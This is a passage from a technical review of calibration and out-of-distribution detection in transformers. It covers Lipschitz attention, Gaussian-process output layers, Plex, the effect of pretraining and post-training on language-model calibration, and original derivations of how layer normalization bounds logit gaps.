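This is 67 times the change in the input when $t = 10$ and 6,667 times when $t = 100$. The ratio grows without limit as $t$ increases, so no number $L$ works. Hyunjik Kim, George Papamakarios and Andriy Mnih proved the general result in 2021. Ye, Ma and colleagues responded with a new attention layer in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023).

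The result assumes unbounded inputs. In most current transformers, layer normalization fixes the size of the vectors that enter attention, so $t$ can't grow without limit. A finite bound then exists, but it may be too large to be useful.

The new model, LRFormer, replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance and divides it by a measure of the overall size of the input:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = -\,\frac{\alpha\,\|q_i - k_j\|^2}{\|Q\|_F\;\max_m \|x_m\|}$$

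Here $\|Q\|_F$ is the length of the vector formed by joining all the queries, $\max_m\|x_m\|$ is the length of the longest token vector, and $\alpha$ is a setting that controls how sharply attention can focus. In the example above, with $\alpha = 1$, the output changes by 1.2 times the change in the input, whether $t$ is 10 or 100.

Ye and colleagues derive a finite but very large bound for a complete layer. Their bound for each layer normalization is the number of entries in the vector times the largest learned scale, divided by the square root of the constant in the normalization's denominator. With 768 entries, a scale of 1 and a typical constant of 0.00001, this gives about 243,000. A layer has two normalizations whose bounds multiply, so the layer's bound exceeds 50 billion.

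A more basic problem is that all of these are upper bounds. They limit how sensitive the network is to small changes, but a network that maps every input to the same point satisfies them. Distance awareness also needs a lower bound, which the derivation doesn't provide.

### What LRFormer achieved

On CIFAR-10, LRFormer had an accuracy of 97.2% and an ECE of 1.2%, against 95.9% and 1.8% for SNGP. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 85.2%, against 79.9% for SNGP. But Ye and colleagues took the figures for the competing methods from earlier papers, which used convolutional networks, so the comparison mixes the effect of the new attention with differences in architecture and training.

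They also ran a fairer test, in which every method used the same six-layer vision transformer. The unfamiliar images were house numbers.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | NLL, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | NLL, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0.755 | 0.70 | 0.783 | 1.79 |
| SNGP | 0.828 | 0.49 | 0.813 | 1.54 |
| LRFormer | 0.850 | 0.44 | 0.842 | 1.40 |

SNGP improved considerably on the plain transformer, and LRFormer improved a little more. On CIFAR-10, their AUROCs differ by less than the reported variation between runs (0.03 for SNGP and 0.05 for LRFormer).

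Another experiment changed only the attention formula and compared checkpoints with about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The ECE was 6.6% with dot products, 4.8% with plain squared distances, 2.8% with a cosine-based formula and 1.8% with LRFormer's formula. The NLL fell much less, from 0.58 with dot products to 0.54 with LRFormer's. Ye and colleagues report the best test values reached during training, so someone choosing a checkpoint without the test labels might get worse results.

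A tight limit on attention lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 56.4% with $\alpha = 1$, 66.0% with $\alpha = 100$, and 62.1% with $\alpha = 1000$. Liu and colleagues describe the same trade-off between preserving distances and being able to learn for spectral normalization.

The most informative experiment for pretrained models may be a minor one in which Ye and colleagues initialized part of the six-layer LRFormer with weights from an ordinary transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They could reuse only the feed-forward layers and position embeddings, whose structure was unchanged. The AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.913 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.842 to 0.869 on CIFAR-100. The gain is almost three times that from SNGP to LRFormer on CIFAR-10, and about equal to it on CIFAR-100. Even partial pretraining thus helped at least as much as the new attention. Ye and colleagues point to Plex, a 2022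 study of reliability in large pretrained models.

LRFormer is awkward to retrofit to a pretrained encoder because it changes the computation that the attention weights were trained for, whereas SNGP leaves attention as it is. Adapting a large language model to use LRFormer would probably require repeating at least part of the pretraining.

### A faster layer on DistilBERT

More recent work has tried to reduce the computation that the output layer requires. Zhao, Tuo and Tian (2026), in *SIKA-GP*, argue that the amount of kernel computation has kept Gaussian processes from wide use with transformer language models. Many approximations summarise the function by its values at $M$ inducing points, and the computation per prediction typically grows at least in proportion to $M$, whereas in SIKA-GP it grows with the logarithm of $M$.

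The saving comes from two simplifications. First, the layer is additive: it gives each feature $x_d$ of the encoder its own one-dimensional Gaussian process and adds up the results,

$$f(x) = \sum_{d} f_d(x_d)$$

Second, each of these processes uses the kernel $e^{-\theta|x - x'|}$ on an evenly spaced grid of $M = 2^L + 1$ points between 0 and 1. For this kernel, Zhao and colleagues construct an exact set of basis functions. Two of them cover the whole interval. The rest are bumps in $L$ levels, with each level's bumps half as wide as those of the level before. At any input, at most one bump per level is nonzero, so the layer evaluates only $L + 2$ functions, which is 9 for a grid of 129 points and 12 for a grid of 1,025. The weights on these functions are independent Gaussians that the layer learns by variational inference. To predict, the layer averages over draws of the output weights,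 without running the encoder again.

The additive form weakens distance awareness, though. Imagine two features that each take the value 0 or 1, and training data that cover the combinations (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The combination (1, 1) is new, but an additive function has to satisfy

$$f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) - f(0,0)$$

so with enough data on the three known combinations, an exact additive Gaussian process would be almost certain about the fourth. A radial kernel over both features together would leave more uncertainty there. An out-of-scope sentence made of familiar ingredients in an unfamiliar combination could slip through in the same way.

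Zhao and colleagues tested the SIKA-GP layer on CLINC with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, as the encoder. They trained on in-scope sentences and ranked the test queries by the entropy of the averaged predictions. The AUROC was 0.859 for SIKA-GP, 0.849 for a dense version of the same additive layer, and 0.841 for SVDKL, an older Gaussian-process layer. Each figure varied by about 0.008 between runs. All three layers had an accuracy of about 95% on in-scope queries. With out-of-scope queries included, their ECE was between 5.3% and 5.4%, with SVDKL marginally the lowest. The clear difference was in speed. A pass over the training data took 3.4 minutes with SIKA-GP, 6.2 with the dense version and 9.4 with SVDKL.

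All three models in this test have a Gaussian-process layer, so the test can't show whether such a layer is better than an ordinary one. Plain BERT-base scored 0.897 on CLINC in the 2022 experiments, higher than all three. The encoders and uncertainty scores differ, so this doesn't prove that the layers did harm, but the test omitted the obvious baselines, a plain DistilBERT and a temperature-scaled one. It also omitted SNGP, although SNGP's output layer already took little compute.

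Zhao and colleagues did include an ordinary classifier in their CIFAR-100 experiments. This convolutional network with the usual output layer had an ECE of 8.7% and an NLL of 1.03. Training the same network from scratch with SIKA-GP improved the ECE to 4.3% but worsened the NLL to 1.25. Both measures improved, to 3.5% and 0.94, only when training started from a pretrained network.

It is also unclear whether a classifier needs a large grid. On CIFAR-10, going from 5 grid points to 1,025 changed accuracy from 94.6% to 94.8% and ECE from 4.2% to 4.1%. The method's logarithmic complexity matters most for large grids, which brought little improvement here. Zhao and colleagues list combining the method with low-rank adapters as future work. That would bring it closer to how people fine-tune large language models.

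## The case that pretraining already supplies much of the uncertainty

LRFormer gained at least as much from partly pretrained weights as from its new attention formula, and SIKA-GP improved both ECE and NLL on CIFAR-100 only when training started from a pretrained network. Perhaps pretraining already corrects most of the overconfidence, leaving little for a posterior or a special output layer to fix. This would require a fine-tuned model to be less confident about inputs that fit none of its classes, and its confidence on all other inputs to match its accuracy.

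### Text classifiers before and after BERT

Text classifiers from before the transformer were almost as confident about text unrelated to their task as about text that belonged to it. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then tested them on text from five other sources, including newsgroup posts about motorcycles and space, image captions, and sentences from a translation dataset. They flagged any text on which a classifier's confidence fell below a threshold, set the threshold so that 95% of the unfamiliar texts were flagged, and counted how many film reviews were flagged as well. Flagging texts at random at the same rate would flag 95% of the reviews too.

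Recurrent networks and models that counted words or averaged word vectors did about as badly as chance. Their false-alarm rate on the newsgroup posts was close to 100%, so they were typically more confident on posts about motorcycles than on film reviews. The pretrained transformers, including BERT and RoBERTa, always beat chance. But RoBERTa's confidence on the translation sentences still overlapped with its confidence on reviews, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe detection with these models as "still far from perfect".

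The amount of text doesn't explain the improvement, since the word vectors in one of the older models were trained on roughly 840 billion tokens, while BERT was trained on about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the data and the self-supervised training task each explain part of the improvement. They leave the rest as an open question.

They also found that a pretrained model is often about as accurate on text from outside the fine-tuning set, so it need not be less confident there. They fine-tuned BERT on telephone transcripts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy was 81.4% on telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Lowering confidence on the letters because they are far from the transcripts would have made calibration worse.

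### Two sets of very similar photographs

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both consist of tiny web photographs and differ only in which things they show, so a classifier trained on one has trouble detecting that images from the other are unfamiliar. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with about 21,000 classes. The best earlier AUROC for spotting CIFAR-10 images was about 0.85. The researchers scored about 0.96 when they did the task themselves.

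In the table, the last column ranks images by the distance from their features to the nearest class average instead of by confidence.

| Network | Labels in pretraining | Accuracy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Yes | 87.0% | 0.812 | 0.817 |
| Large convolutional | Yes | 91.6% | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| Vision transformer | No | 89.0% | 0.813 | 0.888 |
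| Vision transformer, stopped early | Yes | 88.7% | 0.888 | 0.931 |
| Vision transformer | Yes | 91.0% | 0.919 | 0.955 |

Plain confidence from the fully fine-tuned transformer beat every earlier method, with nothing added to the model. But pretraining alone didn't guarantee this. The large convolutional network had the same pretraining data and slightly higher accuracy, but its confidence was a much poorer guide. Labels also mattered, because the model pretrained with them still had an AUROC 0.075 higher than the model pretrained without them when it was stopped early and their accuracies were about the same.

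A further test used CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, and needs no fine-tuning. When it had only the CIFAR-100 names to choose from, its confidence separated CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.695. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names, and scoring each image by the total probability on the original hundred, raised this to 0.947. CLIP could recognise the CIFAR-10 objects, but its confidence only weakly reflected this until their names were among the options.

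### Plex: adding uncertainty methods to large pretrained models

These experiments left open whether uncertainty methods would still improve a pretrained model. In *PLEX*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested several of these methods on 40 datasets and ten kinds of task. Their image models were vision transformers with up to 325 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet-21k or on JFT, a Google collection of up to 4 billion web images. Their text models, with up to 880 million weights, were versions of T5, a transformer that takes text as input and produces text as output.

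Three additions were the main candidates. BatchEnsemble imitates an ensemble inside a single network. All its members share a weight matrix $W$, and member $i$ rescales the rows and columns with two learned vectors:

$$W_i = W \odot r_i s_i^\top$$

In BatchEnsemble, each ensemble member needs 2,048 extra numbers for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, whereas a separate model would need over a million. A heteroscedastic output layer learns how much noise to add to the logits of each input, which suits images whose labels people disagree on. Tran and colleagues also considered the Gaussian-process output layer from SNGP. They chose BatchEnsemble with a heteroscedastic layer for images and with a Gaussian-process layer for text, and called both combinations Plex.

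The table shows how well confidence alone separated familiar from unfamiliar images. All the models used JFT, and the plain model is the same size as the large Plex.

| Model | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | ImageNet vs Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.828 |
| Gaussian-process layer | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.824 |
| Heteroscedastic layer | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.827 |
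| Plex, large | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.831 |
| Plex, medium | 0.925 | 0.906 | 0.801 |
| Plex, small | 0.882 | 0.864 | 0.773 |

The Gaussian-process layer made almost no difference, even when it was used during pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Model size mattered far more than any of the additions, with the large Plex beating the small one by 0.056 to 0.090. On BERT, the layer by itself had raised the AUROC from 0.897 to 0.941, so the lack of spectral normalization in the list of ingredients doesn't seem to explain why the layer helped so little here.

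The scores against Places365, a set of scene photographs, are hard to interpret. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) leaves out a commonly used Places subset because its classes overlap with ImageNet's by 59.5%. A classifier's score drops when it confidently and correctly names an object in such a picture.

The Gaussian-process layer did help on text. Tran and colleagues combined three collections of requests to virtual assistants, including CLINC, and tested whether T5 could spot requests outside its range. The layer raised the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.997 for completely unrelated requests, which cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 1.3% to 0.3%. The gain was smaller, from 0.877 to 0.884, for requests for an unsupported service in a familiar domain. Monte Carlo dropout did better on both, with 0.998 and 0.917.

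Plex also improved calibration. On test images like those used for fine-tuning, ECE was generally below 2.5%, and Plex roughly halved it. On corrupted, redrawn or otherwise shifted images, Plex lowered ECE by about 3 percentage points, and the gain on text was similar. In the text experiments, the choice of method affected calibration more than model size did. This is evidence against the view that pretraining alone is enough. However, Tran and colleagues tested every model without further tuning for each task, so temperature scaling might have improved calibration as much.

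An active-learning experiment with Plex separates the effect of pretraining from that of Plex's additions to the model. With the additions but no pretraining, labelling the images with the least certain predictions worked no better than labelling images at random. After pretraining on JFT, choosing by uncertainty matched the best accuracy of random choice with 32% to 38% fewer labels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with 10% fewer on Places365.

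### Retina scans

Retina scans look very different from web photographs, so they are a harder test of the view that pretraining supplies much of the uncertainty. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned their models to detect diabetic eye disease and compared them with the best convolutional networks trained on the scans alone. The table gives results for single models on scans from the original source and on scans taken in another country with different equipment.

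| Model | Accuracy, same source | NLL, same source | Accuracy, other country | NLL, other country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on scans only | 90.9% | 0.29 | 86.8% | 1.07 |
| Plain, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 89.8% | 0.32 | 87.2% | 0.59 |
| Plex, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 89.8% | 0.28 | 88.4% | 0.44 |

Pretraining did not help on scans from the original source. On the foreign scans, it nearly halved the NLL while accuracy stayed almost the same, so the pretrained model must have made far fewer extremely confident mistakes. This is impressive because the pretraining images look nothing like a retina. Some of the improvement may be due to the transformer's size and architecture, since the comparison networks were much smaller.

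Plex lowered the NLL further, but its image version has no Gaussian-process layer, so such a layer can't explain the improvement. In a separate test, each model referred its least certain cases to a doctor, and Tran and colleagues measured its accuracy on the rest. The model with a Gaussian-process layer scored below the plain model in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. If such a layer were most useful where pretraining helps least, the benefit should have appeared in this test.

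### The same additions at 22 billion weights

A year later, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga et al., 2023) repeated part of the Plex evaluation on ViT-22B, which has almost 70 times as many weights as the largest image model in Plex. The first three columns of results are for ImageNet-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to ImageNet photographs. The last column uses ImageNet photographs, each with a distribution of labels from several people.

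| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC, Places365 | NLL, several labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 70.1% | 1.28 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Plex-L | 71.3% | 1.21 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| ViT-22B | 83.7% | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| ViT-22B with BatchEnsemble | 81.0% | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| ViT-22B with BatchEnsemble and heteroscedastic layer | 80.9% | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

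The plain model's expected calibration error was 0.01 on corrupted photographs, where most networks become overconfident. Both Plex versions were less accurate and had far higher calibration error. They did better than the plain model only on the photographs labelled by several people.

The error was probably underconfidence. At 81% accuracy, an overconfident model would need an average confidence of about 99% to have an ECE of 0.18, and its NLL would then probably be higher than 0.98. Underconfidence would also explain the better score where people disagree about the label. Scaling with a single temperature could correct much of the error, though it wouldn't restore the lost accuracy.

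The comparison isn't a fair test of Plex. Pretraining ViT-22B again would have cost too much, so Dehghani and colleagues added the BatchEnsemble layers only for fine-tuning. In the original experiments on ImageNet, BatchEnsemble had worked better when pretraining included it. They also had to put it in every layer instead of the last few, used just two members, and suspect they searched too few settings. No version had a Gaussian-process layer. The result shows that these additions can do harm when they are added to a very large model only at fine-tuning, but not that a model pretrained with them would be worse.

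BatchEnsemble may add less diversity than an ensemble of separately trained models. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found an ECE of 3.4% for a single model, 3.2% for BatchEnsemble and 0.7% for separately trained models. The BatchEnsemble members made nearly the same predictions. The study didn't test transformers, so it doesn't settle what BatchEnsemble contributed to Plex.

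### Why next-token training can produce calibration

Most language models write free text, in which many different sentences can express the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence in the answer itself. They asked a model the same question 50 times and grouped the replies by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence, then checked whether that group's answer was right.

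Over 650 such evaluations covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, using trivia, other factual questions and mathematics problems. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated in nearly all cases when they answered directly, even those with under a billion weights. Greater accuracy didn't bring better calibration, so a weak model's confidence can still roughly match its accuracy.

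Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions and right on 60% of them. Counting only the choice between its favourite answer and everything else, the average loss is

$$-0.6\log 0.7 - 0.4\log 0.3 = 0.696$$

If a model is 70% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. It can do this by multiplying the probability of every reply that expresses its most likely answer by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, chosen according to its confidence, would lower its loss on test data.

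They then assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn. Whether it is easy depends on how well the model can predict, before writing the first word, how its replies will be distributed. To test this, they trained small adapters to predict that distribution directly from the question. Models whose adapters predicted it well were also better calibrated.

The argument concerns loss on *test* data, which helps to explain why ordinary fine-tuning caused severe overconfidence in the adapter experiments. Fine-tuning made thirty-one passes over 640 questions, and kept lowering the loss on them long after the loss on new questions had begun to rise. Pretraining repeats its data far less, so its training loss remains a good guide to performance on new text. Fine-tuning with the usual loss therefore needn't destroy calibration if it stops before the loss on new data begins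 to rise.

### What post-training does to a calibrated model

Companies usually train a base model to follow instructions before releasing it as an assistant, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Nakkiran and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as some of the evidence that base models have calibrated next-token probabilities, and as one of the works that discuss what can disturb that calibration.

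A reward gives the model different incentives from the pretraining loss. Suppose one answer is right 60% of the time, another is right the remaining 40%, and each right answer earns one point. A model that gives the first answer with probability $q$ earns on average

$$0.6q + 0.4(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This is highest at $q = 1$, so the best policy always gives the same answer. Its measured confidence is then 100%, and its accuracy is 60%.

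The experiments fit this account. Many of the instruction-trained models were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident. Three versions of Mistral-7B help isolate the cause. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers with the usual loss were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also been trained on pairs of better and worse answers through direct preference optimization, was much more miscalibrated.

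Reasoning step by step before answering can also disturb calibration, even in a base model. The model often can't predict its final answer before working through the problem, so the mechanism above no longer applies. On school arithmetic problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the replies because different attempts contained different mistakes.

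Models with both instruction training and step-by-step reasoning were underconfident on these arithmetic problems and overconfident on harder mathematics. A single temperature can't correct both errors, because the first needs sharper probabilities and the second needs softer ones.

Developers can also train for calibration directly. *CALIBER* (2026) trains language models to estimate their confidence before and after reasoning. In models of 7 and 30 billion weights, training on mathematics problems also improved calibration on difficult science questions and trivia, although clear errors remained on these unfamiliar tasks. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) instead measured the confidence that models state in words, and found it systematically too high in models that take both images and text. Models trained to reason about images were better calibrated than the others, even at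 similar accuracy on mathematics.

### Recent vision models: too little confidence as well as too much

Vision models that match images with text can be reasonably calibrated on a task they were not trained on. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one such model averaged 74.3% accuracy and 4.4% ECE across ten sets of specialised images. Its ECE was 1.6% on a collection of everyday objects and 9.1% on satellite images, which are less common on the web.

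These figures depend on how the model turns similarities into probabilities. CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google, score the similarity between the image and each class name from −1 to 1. If these scores go straight into a softmax with 1,000 classes, the confidence can't exceed about 0.7%, even with a similarity of 1 for one class and −1 for all the others. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) treats this as severe underconfidence and corrects it with a temperature. The method needs no labelled data from the new source, because it chooses the temperature that brings the predictions closest to those of a classifier trained on the task. That classifier is somewhat overconfident on new data, but its probabilities are still a more useful guide than nearly uniform ones.

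A temperature can correct this sort of underconfidence because it is a matter of scale. Miscalibration was harder to correct in a specialised medical task. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes nine classifiers for retina photographs. One used DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta pretrained without labels, with low-rank adapters. Its ECE was 11.4% on photographs from the dataset used for development and 17.4% on photographs from another dataset. Isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with a success rate estimated from labelled examples, lowered these to 7.2% and 14.2%. Even after pretraining and recalibration, the error on the second dataset was large for a diagnosis.

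### Were the unfamiliar inputs ever far from the pretraining data?

The transformer that recognised CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has labels for cats, ships and trucks, so it had already learned what such things look like. Similarly, the newsgroup posts that were new to a film-review classifier are ordinary English, which is common in pretraining corpora. In both cases, the inputs were far from the fine-tuning data but close to the pretraining data, so the experiments provide little evidence about inputs that are far from both.

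The theory has the same restriction. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that each set of test questions makes up a reasonably large part of the pretraining distribution, so their argument gives no reason to expect calibration on questions from outside that distribution.

Direct tests suggest that overlap between the training and test data accounts for some of the benefit. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) removed test images that were the same as or similar to CLIP's training images. The results indicated that this overlap explained part of CLIP's robustness to naturally occurring changes in images. *In or Out?* (2023) introduced NINCO, a set of images checked to contain no ImageNet-1K objects, and divided its 64 classes by whether the larger ImageNet-21k includes them. Most models were better at detecting the included classes as outside ImageNet-1K, though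 the two groups differ in size and difficulty.

On the NINCO classes missing from ImageNet-21k, confidence was a poor way to detect unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k also accepted 64.8% of the unfamiliar ones. Another transformer, with the same pretraining data and slightly higher accuracy but a different training recipe, accepted 75.1%. Still, models pretrained only on ImageNet-21k were the best detectors both for these classes and for those included in ImageNet-21k, so overlap with the pretraining classes can't fully explain their performance.

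A test on DNA sequences is cleaner because it involves no web data. Fort and colleagues pretrained a small transformer on unlabelled bacterial DNA and fine-tuned it to recognise ten classes of bacteria. The unfamiliar test sequences came from classes discovered after 2016, while the pretraining data contained only classes discovered earlier. Plain confidence reached an AUROC of 0.735, compared with 0.658 for a convolutional network without pretraining. Pretraining, or the change of architecture that came with it, helped with classes the model had never seen, but the AUROC was still far below the 0.919 for photographs whose subjects were familiar from pretraining.

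Plex shows a similar pattern across its image datasets. Its overall scores tended to be lower on satellite images, tissue samples and pet breeds that are mostly missing from JFT, while the size of the fine-tuning set made no clear difference.

Detectors can fail even on images that look ordinary. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collects 655 unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the best of 21 detectors accepted 65.0% of these unfamiliar ones, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. The Fi-ImageNet-1k images come from the same source as the familiar ones, so detectors cannot use differences in style or picture quality to tell them apart.

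The objection about overlap matters less to someone who wants a working product. They need confidence to drop on the off-topic inputs that people actually send, even if those inputs aren't entirely new to the model. A request for a joke is much like the pretraining data, but the weather chatbot should still recognise that it isn't about the weather. If pretraining helps the chatbot do this, users benefit even if the help comes from overlap.

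The reply is weaker for a hospital with a new type of scanner or a company with a private archive. Their inputs may be far from both datasets, and they often can't check because developers keep the pretraining data secret. They can only measure calibration on their own labelled examples, which have to come from the new scanner or the archive.

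## Whether the ray-scaling argument applies to transformers

A theorem could describe how confidence behaves even where nobody has labelled examples. For ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues proved the discouraging result that confidence tends to 100% as an input moves away along a ray. Their proof assumes that the network is made of finitely many affine pieces, that inputs can be multiplied by any number, and that no piece treats two classes identically. Transformers don't meet these conditions, so the proof doesn't apply to them, though its conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

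### Which inputs can move along a ray

A language model reads a finite string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The word "cat" can't be multiplied by 100, so there is no ray to follow. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a limit of 4,096 tokens per text, the number of possible inputs is enormous but finite, so some input has the highest confidence. That confidence is below 1 because the softmax never returns exactly 1, though the gap may be as small as $10^{-50}$. The embedding vectors inside the model can be multiplied, but almost no result would match anything a user can type. Text becomes unfamiliar through new words, topics and combinations, which the theorem doesn't cover.

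A vision transformer's input can be scaled along a ray because it consists of numerical pixel values, which the model multiplies by a matrix to get each patch's first vector. As with the earlier image classifiers, the ray soon leaves the range of valid pixel values.

Tabular data is the most realistic case, because many columns have no natural maximum. If someone enters a blood test result in the wrong unit, the value can be 1,000 times too large, and the model receives it like any other number.

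### Why transformers have no affine pieces

Neither attention nor normalization is affine, even over a small region, because attention multiplies token vectors by one another and normalization divides by a standard deviation. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) notes that the softmax denominator in attention has long made it hard to analyse transformers by counting linear regions, as people do for ReLU networks.

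Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) observed this difference in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*. They moved ImageNet photographs in a straight line through input space, in 50 small steps, and measured how much the features before the output layer changed direction between steps. In two convolutional networks, the features moved almost straight. In two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, they turned sharply during the first steps for some images and then straightened out. Both transformers were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while the convolutional networks were overconfident. Because the steps were tiny, the experiment only shows how the models behave near the data.

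The division in layer normalization changes the outcome for transformers. Curvature alone wouldn't prevent growing confidence. Many transformers use GELU units, which are smooth but behave almost exactly like ReLUs for large inputs. A network of GELU units without normalization would have no affine pieces, but its logits could still grow in proportion to the distance.

### A limit on the gap between logits

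Layer normalization removes the length of a vector and keeps its direction. *Traveling Words* (2023) describes how it places a vector with $d$ entries on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, which the learned gains stretch into an ellipsoid and the learned bias shifts off-centre. Riechers (2024) points out in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* that, strictly speaking, the results lie inside the ellipsoid, typically near its surface.

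*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that the final normalization puts the logits of nearly all language models on a high-dimensional ellipse, exactly enough to identify which model produced an output. In tests on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss, every output lay several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced it than to those of the other models.

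The next step is a short original calculation, not a published theorem. Let $u$ be the normalized vector before the gains $g$ and bias $b$, and let $D = w_k - w_l$ be the difference between the output weights of two classes. Leaving out any bias in the output layer, the gap between their logits is $(g \odot D)\cdot u + D \cdot b$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

$$|\text{gap}| \le \sqrt{d}\,\|g \odot D\| + |D \cdot b|$$

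The right-hand side depends only on the trained weights, so the gap stays below a fixed number however far the input moves, and confidence can't tend to 1. Whether two classes have identical rows no longer matters either, because the gap can't grow without limit in either case.

A bounded gap can still be very large. For $d = 768$, the size of BERT-base, with gains of 1, no bias, and a weight difference of length 1, the gap can be at most $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. With two classes, a gap of 27.7 gives a confidence of about $1 - 10^{-12}$, which is practically the certainty the ReLU theorem predicts. With $d = 4{,}096$, as in Llama-2-7B, a weight difference of the same length allows a gap of 64.

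How close an input gets to the limit depends on the angle between $u$ and $D$. In the 768-entry example, the gap is 27.7 times the cosine of that angle, so a cosine of 0.25 is enough for 99.9% confidence. If the final vector pointed in a random direction, the gap would have a standard deviation of 1, and confidence would be below 73% about two thirds of the time. A transformer would therefore have suitably low confidence on unfamiliar inputs if their final vectors pointed in random directions, but nothing in the architecture causes this.

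### Following an image along the ray

One can also work out where the final vector goes as the pixels grow. This derivation is again original. It assumes a design that normalizes the input of every block, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes as consistent practice in modern models. (Early transformers normalized each block's output instead.)

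Let patch $i$ have pixels $p_i$, let $E$ be the embedding matrix, and let $a_i$ be the learned vector that marks the patch's position. If we multiply all pixels by $\alpha$, the residual stream for that patch ends up as

$$h_i = \alpha E p_i + a_i + r_i(\alpha)$$

where $r_i$ is the sum of everything the layers have added. Each block reads only normalized vectors. Attention returns weighted averages of values computed from them, and a feed-forward layer applies a continuous function to them, so neither can produce an output beyond a fixed size. The first term grows with $\alpha$ and the other two don't.

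Suppose that a patch embedding has length 10 and that the other terms add up to at most 30. At the normal scale, the layers' outputs can easily outweigh the embedding. At $\alpha = 100$, the embedding has length 1,000, and the layers can turn the vector by at most about 1.7 degrees. After normalization, every layer receives practically the same vector for this patch, the direction of $Ep_i$, as if no earlier layer had processed it. The position vector is also negligible.

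The effect on confidence depends on which vector the classifier uses. In the original vision transformer, the classifier uses only the class token, a learned vector that collects information from the patches through attention. Larger pixel values don't change the token's starting value, and the layers add only bounded amounts to it. Since the patches it attends to approach fixed vectors, the class token does too. Confidence therefore levels off at a value that depends on which patches the image contains but hardly at all on their positions.

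Other vision transformers average the final patch vectors. As $\alpha$ grows, the raw embeddings dominate this average, and the layers' contributions become negligible. After normalization, the classifier receives only the direction of $E\bar{p}$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average patch. It was never trained to classify such inputs, so its confidence settles at a more or less arbitrary level. Without a final normalization, the gap between two logits would be $\alpha\,D\cdot E\bar{p}$ plus a bounded amount, and confidence would tend to 1 for almost every image, as in a ReLU network.

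| What the classifier reads | Final vector far along the ray | Gap between logits |
|---|---|---|
| Class token, with or without a final normalization | A fixed vector that depends on the patches | Levels off |
| Average of patches, with a final normalization | Direction of the average raw patch | Levels off |
| Average of patches, without one | Grows in proportion to $\alpha$ | Grows without limit |

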